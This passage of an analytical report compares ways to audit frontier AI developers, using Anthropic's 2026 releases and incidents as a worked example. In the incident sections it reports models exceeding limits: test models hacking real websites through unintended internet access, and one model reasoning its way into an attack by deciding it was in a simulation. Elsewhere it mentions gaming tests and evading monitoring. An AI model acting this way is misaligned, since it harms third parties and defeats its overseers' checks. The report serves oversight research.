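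Even if only releases suspend the finding, a two-week review leaves it suspended 23% of the time for a developer that releases a model every two months, and half the time for one that releases every four weeks. Buyers might learn to ignore a certificate that is suspended so often, but a suspended finding gives them accurate information, whereas an annual report looks equally valid all year. The developer can avoid the gap by giving the auditor the new model two weeks before release. In the example, the tests would then have ended on 22 March.

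### The four AI Assurance Levels

A three-week audit and a three-year audit could both produce a conditional finding, so readers also need to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. API access to several versions of one system, and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the documents | Differences between documents and practice, and undisclosed systems |
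| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Internal records, interviews, and tests with safeguards removed | Negligence, and test results the company has cherry-picked | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sustained concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
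| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on hardware | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading companies. They concede that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under the standards of some other industries. They intend AAL-4 for cases as demanding as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

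Their summary describes the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, as not yet feasible, but the detailed discussion calls only AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 at least "very difficult." In January 2026 they guessed that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

The main difficulty is proving that the evidence is complete. An employee can carry model weights out of a building on a USB stick, and an engineer can disable a safeguard with one small change. To rule out such events, auditors would need to account for how the company uses its computing power and perhaps pay rewards to whistleblowers. A developer could also use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, to prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else, but these are still too slow for practical use at this scale. A simpler option is to embed auditors in the company,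 as METR now does at Anthropic.

This is a problem for live certification because the table of methods includes automatic downgrading only at AAL-3, a level that its own proponents consider out of reach for now. At AAL-2, auditors would check that the deployed model is the one they tested, but would do only limited monitoring after that. A developer and an auditor could still follow the example schedule by hand, since it needs only a notice, a collection of test requests and a public page.

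An AAL-2 audit takes months, so an auditor could not repeat it in full for a developer that releases a model every two months. The auditor would have to keep the findings about governance and retest only what the new model affects, which is sensible only if the auditor knows what that is.

### Money and people

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Six AAL-1 audits a year, one per release, would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million. That is about 0.4% to 0.7% of revenue for the smallest company that needs an audit in Illinois, which would have revenue of $500 million. Cost is therefore a weak objection for companies of this size, though it could matter for smaller ones.

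The shortage of auditors is a better objection. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took about two and a half people 11 weeks and covered one question. If a full safety framework raised 24 questions of similar difficulty, assessing it once would take 660 person-weeks, or about 15 people for a year. The six companies in the White House accord would need about 90 people. That is a small number for a profession, but these auditors would have to understand frontier models, and many people with that knowledge own shares in the companies they would be auditing.

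Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the client and let other specialists take part if they disclose their shares. They would also train academics and graduate students, and accredit people in specialties such as biosecurity. Auditors may still refuse the riskiest clients for fear of being sued for far more than their fees, so they also propose limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. These are reasonable ways to find 90 people over several years, but the accord's signatories have promised to appoint their auditors by 31 December 2026.

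Some of the proposal's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, organizations that would probably get some of this work.

### SOC 2 with quarterly tests of AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, already sells AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents with scheduled retests. AI agents are programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as answering customers or writing code. In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA announced a joint offering that pairs AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination of a company's general controls (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

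AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC first helps the company seeking certification fix any gaps, then tests its AI agent by attacking it. Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited for this work, says the tests look for invented answers, leaked data, harmful outputs, unsafe use of tools, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. An accredited audit firm then examines the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard.

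For AIUC-1 certification, AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and an audit firm reviews the certified company's operational, legal and technical controls once a year. The tests involve thousands of scenarios based on real incidents, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026), which covers Fieldguide, a company whose agents help auditors.

The visible results so far are mostly certificates. KPMG has one for an agentic system of its own and names Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other holders. BlackLine, which makes financial software, announced its certificate in November (Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). A list of holders doesn't show how often agents fail a retest or whether any company has lost its certificate for failing one. Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and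 advises buyers to ask for the latest retest.

The retests also happen on a fixed schedule, regardless of when the agent changes. If a company moves its agent to a new model the day after a test, customers could use an untested combination of agent and model for up to three months. A developer that released a model every two months would release at least one more in that time.

AIUC-1 certifies "a specific AI system or product" (Cloud Security Alliance, *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, 2025), not a developer's safety framework. Cursor's certificate, for example, is not evidence that the companies whose models Cursor uses tested those models for dangerous capabilities or protected their weights. The scope can be narrow even for agents, because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent" and the company seeking certification chooses which agent to submit.

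The most serious criticism is that one company, AIUC, writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that a lax certificate would hurt AIUC, which would have to pay when an insured agent caused a loss.

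This is a real incentive, and neither SOC 2 auditors nor FedRAMP assessors have one quite like it. But it applies only to the losses AIUC insures. A certified company that buys no policy costs AIUC nothing when its agent fails, and an insurer can protect itself by charging a higher premium or capping payments. More audit firms are entering the market, including Sensiba (2026), which announced its accreditation in November, but the conflict will remain until another organization runs the tests instead of AIUC.

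The SOC 2 half of the offering may change too. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the AICPA has published a draft update of the criteria and is taking comments until 15 January 2027.

### Safety cases tied to indicators

Under live certification, the auditor decides when a finding has lapsed. Researchers applied a different idea, the dynamic safety case, to frontier AI in 2024. The developer links measurements to its own argument that a model is safe, and must revise the argument when a measurement crosses a limit.

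British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In established practice, engineers start writing a safety case when development begins and revise it until they retire the system, so a safety case should be dynamic anyway.

Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe to deploy partly because its classifier stops nearly all requests for help with weapons. Every week it tries 300 test attacks, and it must revise the safety case if four or more (over 1%) succeed. If the true success rate is a tolerable 0.5%, chance alone will produce four or more successes in 6.5% of weeks, or about three false alarms a year. A safety case with ten such independent indicators would have about 34 false alarms a year. Staff who had to reopen the safety case about every 11 days would soon treat revising it as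 a formality.

The developer could reduce false alarms by acting only after two bad weeks in a row. Ten indicators would then produce about two false alarms a year. If the true success rate rose to 2%, the developer would have a 73% chance of noticing within two weeks, compared with 85% within one week if it acted after a single bad week. The slower detection seems acceptable for a slow decline but not for a sudden failure, so the developer might still act after a single bad week for its most dangerous risks.

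Developers have adopted safety cases more clearly than automatic triggers. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle" and can draw on monitoring after release. That wording permits a revision but doesn't commit OpenAI to one when a particular measurement gets worse.

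Feakins and colleagues make a more fundamental criticism of how AI researchers use safety cases. Most AI safety cases argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engineers test engines against bird strikes, but they consider an aircraft safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, not because it hasn't crashed in tests. Critics use the term "paper safety" for a case written at the end to justify a decision already made. Indicators don't solve this problem, because every indicator can stay within its limit while the argument omits the most important danger.

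Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risks from the start of development. A written argument also helps outside verification because an auditor can challenge each step. At AAL-2, auditors would verify most or all of the safety case.

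A developer that picks its own indicators can still choose ones that rarely change, or train its models to do well on the tests behind them. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and keep their test questions private. Auditors could also plant recognizable text in the questions to help detect whether a later model was trained on them. These steps make cheating harder, but results are less comparable between audits because the measures keep changing.

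### A body to inspect the auditors

All these proposals depend on auditors doing the work properly, and the Delve allegations give reason not to assume they will. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB, which Congress created after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. A government would approve its standards. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, fine them or withdraw their accreditation, and refer serious cases for enforcement. As a private organization, it could pay more than a government agency to compete with AI companies for staff.

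A second auditor can inspect an audit by repeating it with the same access. If the two disagree, either one of them did poor work or the criteria are too vague. Repeating the audit is more demanding than reading the first auditor's files.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the White House accord for not defining who may assess a developer, and calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of assessors' work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments. OpenAI has announced support for SB 813 and AB 1405, the California bills on AI auditing.

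The inspectors would come from the same small pool as the auditors and might be reluctant to punish former colleagues or future employers. Brundage and colleagues would therefore reserve a significant share of the board for people from outside both industries and let several governments appoint members. They would also write lasting goals into the standards and let the methods change, to keep the rules from falling behind the technology.

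Because legislation could take years, one interim proposal is for philanthropists, insurers and others to pay for public reports, at least quarterly, on the number and quality of AI audits. Such reports could expose an auditor that hides its methods or conflicts of interest. They could not settle whether METR was right about Anthropic, because their writers would see the same redacted documents as everyone else.

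## One developer's 2026 releases under each regime

The examples so far have used invented developers. Anthropic's 2026 record can replace them because Anthropic dates its framework revisions, risk reports and incident disclosures. Anthropic (2026) lists the versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic's change log explains most of them. *Updates* gives the dates of much of METR's published work.

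| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 February | Anthropic publishes a report on the sabotage risk from its new model, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 24 February | Framework version 3.0 replaces version 2.2. The first Risk Report also comes out this month |
| 2 April | Version 3.1 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview is in use. Anthropic learns that contractors have misused an access key, and its classifiers start to run on contractors' chats |
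| April | A model takes harmful action outside a test for the first time. Nobody notices |
| 29 April | Version 3.2 |
| 26 May | Version 3.3 |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 8 July | Version 3.4 |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review its test transcripts |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses incidents in its cybersecurity tests |
| 14 August | The second Risk Report, on the position at 15 July, discloses the contractor problems |
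| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes a further report on the cybersecurity incidents |
| By 22 September | Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 have also come out |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 9 October | Anthropic discloses unintended actions on real websites |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a pause in the general release of new advanced models |

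Three of the release dates are assumptions. The table dates Opus 4.8 by Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), since a system card accompanies a release, and Opus 5.5 by the day METR published its evaluation. METR's list has no entry for Mythos 5.1, so the table uses 1 September, the date given earlier for METR's evaluation of that model. The table names nine models, and there may have been others. The April and July dates for the test incidents come from a letter to Anthropic from the office of Representative Greg Casar. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) is the source for the pause.

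### Opus 4.8 under five designs

Suppose each design had been in place since before 2026. How soon would an outsider have learned anything about Opus 4.8?

The comparison needs some more assumptions. The annual auditor reports six weeks after the year ends, and the monthly files go out a week after each month ends. An independent assessor checks the files, the change notices and the automated checks once a year, on the auditor's schedule. The embedded evaluators publish a short summary on release day, then spend 11 weeks on a full review and one more week publishing it, which was METR's pace in its research assessment. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond its most capable model, so the release would count as an adaptive change under the earlier illustration based on FedRAMP 20x.

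| Design | What an outsider knows on 28 May | First independent conclusion | Incidents it could have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual Type II audit | How the controls worked in 2025 | Mid-February 2027, after 8.5 months | The missing classifiers, if the audit covered contractors |
| Monthly monitoring files | The developer's own records to the end of April | Mid-February 2027 | The two contractor problems, but only once Anthropic had found them |
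| Notice of significant changes | Nothing. The notice is due by 11 June | Mid-February 2027 | Probably none, since nobody had recorded the faults as changes |
| Automated checks | The latest result of every check | Mid-February 2027 | Missing classifiers and open test environments within a day, if the checks covered them |
| Embedded evaluators | A short outside summary | 28 May for the summary, 20 August for the full review | Any of them, if the evaluators looked in the right place |

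The actual review was slower than the one in the last row. METR lists no separate evaluation of Opus 4.8, and its first review of a risk assessment covering the model came on 20 October, 145 days after the system card. The embedded team had only just started work by then.

If Anthropic had called Opus 4.8 a transformative change, it would have sent its first notice in mid-April. Outsiders would have had six weeks' warning of the release but no test results. Anthropic revised its framework twice during those six weeks.

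### What each design would have caught

Whether an audit would have caught the gap in safeguards on contractors' chats depends on its scope. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people whom outside vendors had vetted had access through the platforms where the biological-weapons classifiers were off. The gap opened in May 2025, so an audit of that year could have reported it in mid-February 2026, about two months before Anthropic closed it. But management's description sets the scope of such an audit, and it would probably have omitted those platforms, since Anthropic later admitted that its February Risk Report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

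Monthly files would have missed the gap while it was open. The software flag that switched off the classifiers also switched off logging, so a file compiled from the logs would have omitted this traffic. AT&T's method of comparing totals might have worked better. The contractors generated about 400,000 exchanges a day, and comparing the computing power used with the requests logged could have exposed a difference that large. A simpler check is to send a harmless test request through every platform each night and see whether the classifier blocks it.

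Once Anthropic knew of a problem, though, monthly files would have reported it much sooner than its Risk Report did. In April, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained a key and used models outside their assigned work. It contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. A file for April would have gone out on 7 May, 14 weeks before the public heard about the incident.

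The incidents in cybersecurity tests are harder to find by sampling. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. Reading 25 of those transcripts at random would have given an auditor about a 0.05% chance of finding one of the three, and reading 1,000 only a 2% chance. But an auditor could have discovered the problem without finding an attack, because any one of these runs could have shown that the environment was wrongly open to the internet.

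Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, says cybersecurity tests should by default run in an isolated environment with no internet access, and that staff should verify this before every test. This check is well suited to automation. A program could try to reach an outside address from inside the environment and block the test if it succeeds. An assessor could deliberately enable internet access to see whether the program detects it.

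Embedded evaluators would have needed some luck to notice that the classifiers were off for contractors. The classifiers were still off when METR published the results of its attack on Anthropic's monitoring in March, but METR had apparently been testing other systems.

Casar's office points out that Anthropic started to review its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. None of the five designs would have relayed OpenAI's warning to other developers. A regulator could do this with little effort by telling every developer about each serious incident and setting a deadline to check for the same fault.

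### Nine releases are too few to sample

If the developer had skipped a required test for one of the nine releases, an auditor who examined three at random would have had a two-in-three chance of missing it. With so few releases, the auditor should examine all of them.

The releases also differed too much for one to represent another. Opus 4.8 was a modest update by Anthropic's account, whereas Mowshowitz describes the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as several release cycles' worth. A committee that signs off a modest update on time may behave quite differently when the tests for a much stronger model come back late and customers are waiting. Averaging the two cases would hide how the committee handled the stronger model, which is the case that matters.

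Sampling is still useful within a release. A model's tests produce thousands of transcripts, and an auditor can check a random sample to see whether staff scored them correctly. The auditor would examine every release decision but only some of the records behind each one.

A list of public releases would also be incomplete. The August report covers two internal models, and Mowshowitz reads its account of Model 2 to mean that the model could be several releases ahead for internal purposes. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), an internal model must appear in a Risk Report only if Anthropic determines that certain risks from it significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. An auditor would therefore need the full model inventory described earlier and would test the decisions to leave some models out of the report.

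### Six versions of the framework in one year

Anthropic revised its framework five times in 2026, so an auditor of the calendar year would have to apply six versions.

| Version | In force in 2026 | Days | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1 January to 23 February | 54 | None this year |
| 3.0 | 24 February to 1 April | 37 | A complete rewrite, with regular Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April to 28 April | 27 | A clearer threshold for automated AI research |
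| 3.2 | 29 April to 25 May | 27 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May to 7 July | 43 | A new threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | From 8 July | 177, if it lasts the year | Probably the rules on redactions and on the dates that reports cover |

A control that runs every quarter might never have operated under version 3.1 or 3.2. This doesn't matter for most controls, because the revision didn't change them and the auditor can treat the whole year as one period. Changes to thresholds do matter, because the same test result can have different consequences before and after the change.

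Version 3.3 took effect two days before Opus 4.8 came out, so Anthropic must have run many of the model's tests while version 3.2 was in force. The Next Web reports that the old threshold for novel weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant people, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report says that Anthropic's models may give those people significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. An auditor who applied the old wording to Mythos Preview, which was in use in April, might have concluded that it met the old threshold.

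Anthropic says the revision better tracks the threat it is worried about, which may well be true. Mowshowitz accepts the substitution of expertise as the main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to the same weapon. An auditor can, without settling this, judge each decision by the version in force on the day Anthropic made it and separately list every decision that would have gone the other way under the previous version. Readers would then see if a threshold had moved shortly before a model would have crossed it.

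Anthropic makes changes to its safety framework easier to track by keeping old versions online and publishing marked-up copies of most revisions. It must also publish each new version no later than the day it takes effect. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that some developers had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily distinguish this from legitimate adaptation.

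Even with a log, a revision can turn a failure into a pass. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the extra time had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months. An auditor would have recorded an exception for the same work under the old version but not under the new one. Six months may be the better interval, but readers should know that Anthropic changed the rule after missing the deadline.

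### How much of a framework an auditor can test

Stelling and colleagues graded 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best practice of every developer would have scored 54%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

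These scores measure how much a framework contains, so 34% is not the share of Anthropic's promises that an auditor could test. Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, not what companies do, and they did so before version 3.0. But they too concluded that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept a vague commitment. Most developers used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

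Several commitments in version 3.4 are precise enough to test easily. A Risk Report must describe the position as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, and the August report was published exactly 30 days after that date. The next report is due by mid-February 2027. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted text, and the board must get quarterly updates on reports of possible policy violations by staff.

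An auditor could conclude little about other commitments, because two auditors could read the same records and disagree about whether Anthropic had met them. When Anthropic permanently changes its safeguards, it should make "a strong attempt" to keep the change from significantly increasing risk. It must also publish an extra analysis for a public model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed.

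Another weakness is that the duty to get an outside review depends partly on Anthropic's own judgment. A full review is compulsory only if a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. METR thought it plausible that the July models had crossed an early-warning threshold for this risk. An auditor could still record no exception after confirming that Anthropic had not concluded that its own threshold was crossed. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but it had not done so for the August report.

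The February rewrite made some parts of the framework easier to audit and others harder. It added reports with deadlines, but it also moved Anthropic's most ambitious safety standards into recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. Some goals in its safety roadmap are quite testable, even though they are "not hard commitments". One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was to find, by 1 January 2027, at least as many ways around the weapons classifiers as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic says it achieved this on 6 October. An auditor could repeat that comparison, which makes the goal easier to verify than a binding promise to make a strong attempt.

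### Whether working controls matter if the model is dangerous

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy already provides for something like a Type II audit. About once a year, Anthropic will commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

Critics of this kind of audit can object that every procedure might work while the model is still dangerous. In one test incident, according to Anthropic's account quoted in the letter from Casar's office, Mythos 5 correctly recognized that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. A signature on the release form doesn't show whether a model will behave this way. Strict compliance can even make things slightly worse if a team rushes its tests to meet a deadline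 like the one Anthropic missed in 2024.

Mowshowitz gives the best argument on the other side. He wants developers to honor a threshold even when crossing it seems harmless, because people who are rushing to release a model will find reasons why the crossing doesn't count. He accepts that rules must sometimes be loosened but wants a much higher bar for that, especially when a decision is pending. He expects that developers would currently change or ignore a threshold if crossing it looked harmless, but would be careful with a model that was obviously risky but technically below the threshold.

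The two sides disagree about a real case, METR's November review. If only danger matters, nothing important went wrong, because METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low. But an early warning is useful only if the developer responds while the risk is still low, so the low risk doesn't excuse missing the warning.

The year's other incidents are also a reason to check the controls. The missing classifiers, the misused key and the open test environments were all ordinary failures, which a competent tester could have found without knowing how dangerous the models were. The missing classifiers may have done no direct harm. Anthropic had a model search all the contractors' messages, and staff who read the most suspicious remaining transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse. But the company concluded that other, similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely, so the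 failure was also evidence about controls nobody had tested yet.

This record is biased because it includes only problems that somebody noticed. A dangerous ability that no test measured would not appear in it, and an audit of procedures wouldn't find it either. Evaluators are therefore worth paying for as well, but the simpler failures still shouldn't go undiscovered for eleven months.

### Who writes the criteria, who pays and who reads

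Developers usually write their own criteria, and sometimes the law intends them to. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) explains that California's frontier AI law lets companies design their own risk management because they have much of the expertise, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. This is reasonable while the science is young, but verification then has to check whether the companies' rules are any good, which a compliance audit does not do.

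Developers also tend to pay for their own evaluations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it and says that pooled or government funding would be better. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation on risk assessment, auditing and embedded evaluators, which could attach legal consequences to a bad finding. The consequences of a bad finding currently vary a great deal.

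| Case | Who writes the criteria | Who pays | Who reads the findings | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | The AICPA, though the company picks its controls | The company | Customers and a few others | An exception or a qualified opinion, and perhaps lost sales |
| FedRAMP | The government, though under 20x the provider designs its own measurements | The provider | Federal agencies | A repair plan, then suspension or revocation |
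| Continuous auditing in finance | Mostly the company's own auditors | The company | Managers and the board | An internal investigation |
| Facebook, 2012 order | Largely Facebook | Facebook | The FTC, and the public in redacted form | Nothing automatic, but the FTC could go to court |
| Illinois law, from 2028 | The developer, on topics set by law | The developer | The state and the public, in redacted form | Up to $1 million for a first violation, then up to $3 million |
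| White House accord | The developers | The developers | A committee of each company's board | Nothing specified |
| Anthropic's procedural review | Anthropic | Anthropic | No outside reader specified | Nothing specified |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, partly using Anthropic's thresholds | METR's donors | The public, except for redactions | Bad publicity |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | The company seeking the certificate | Mostly business customers | No certificate |
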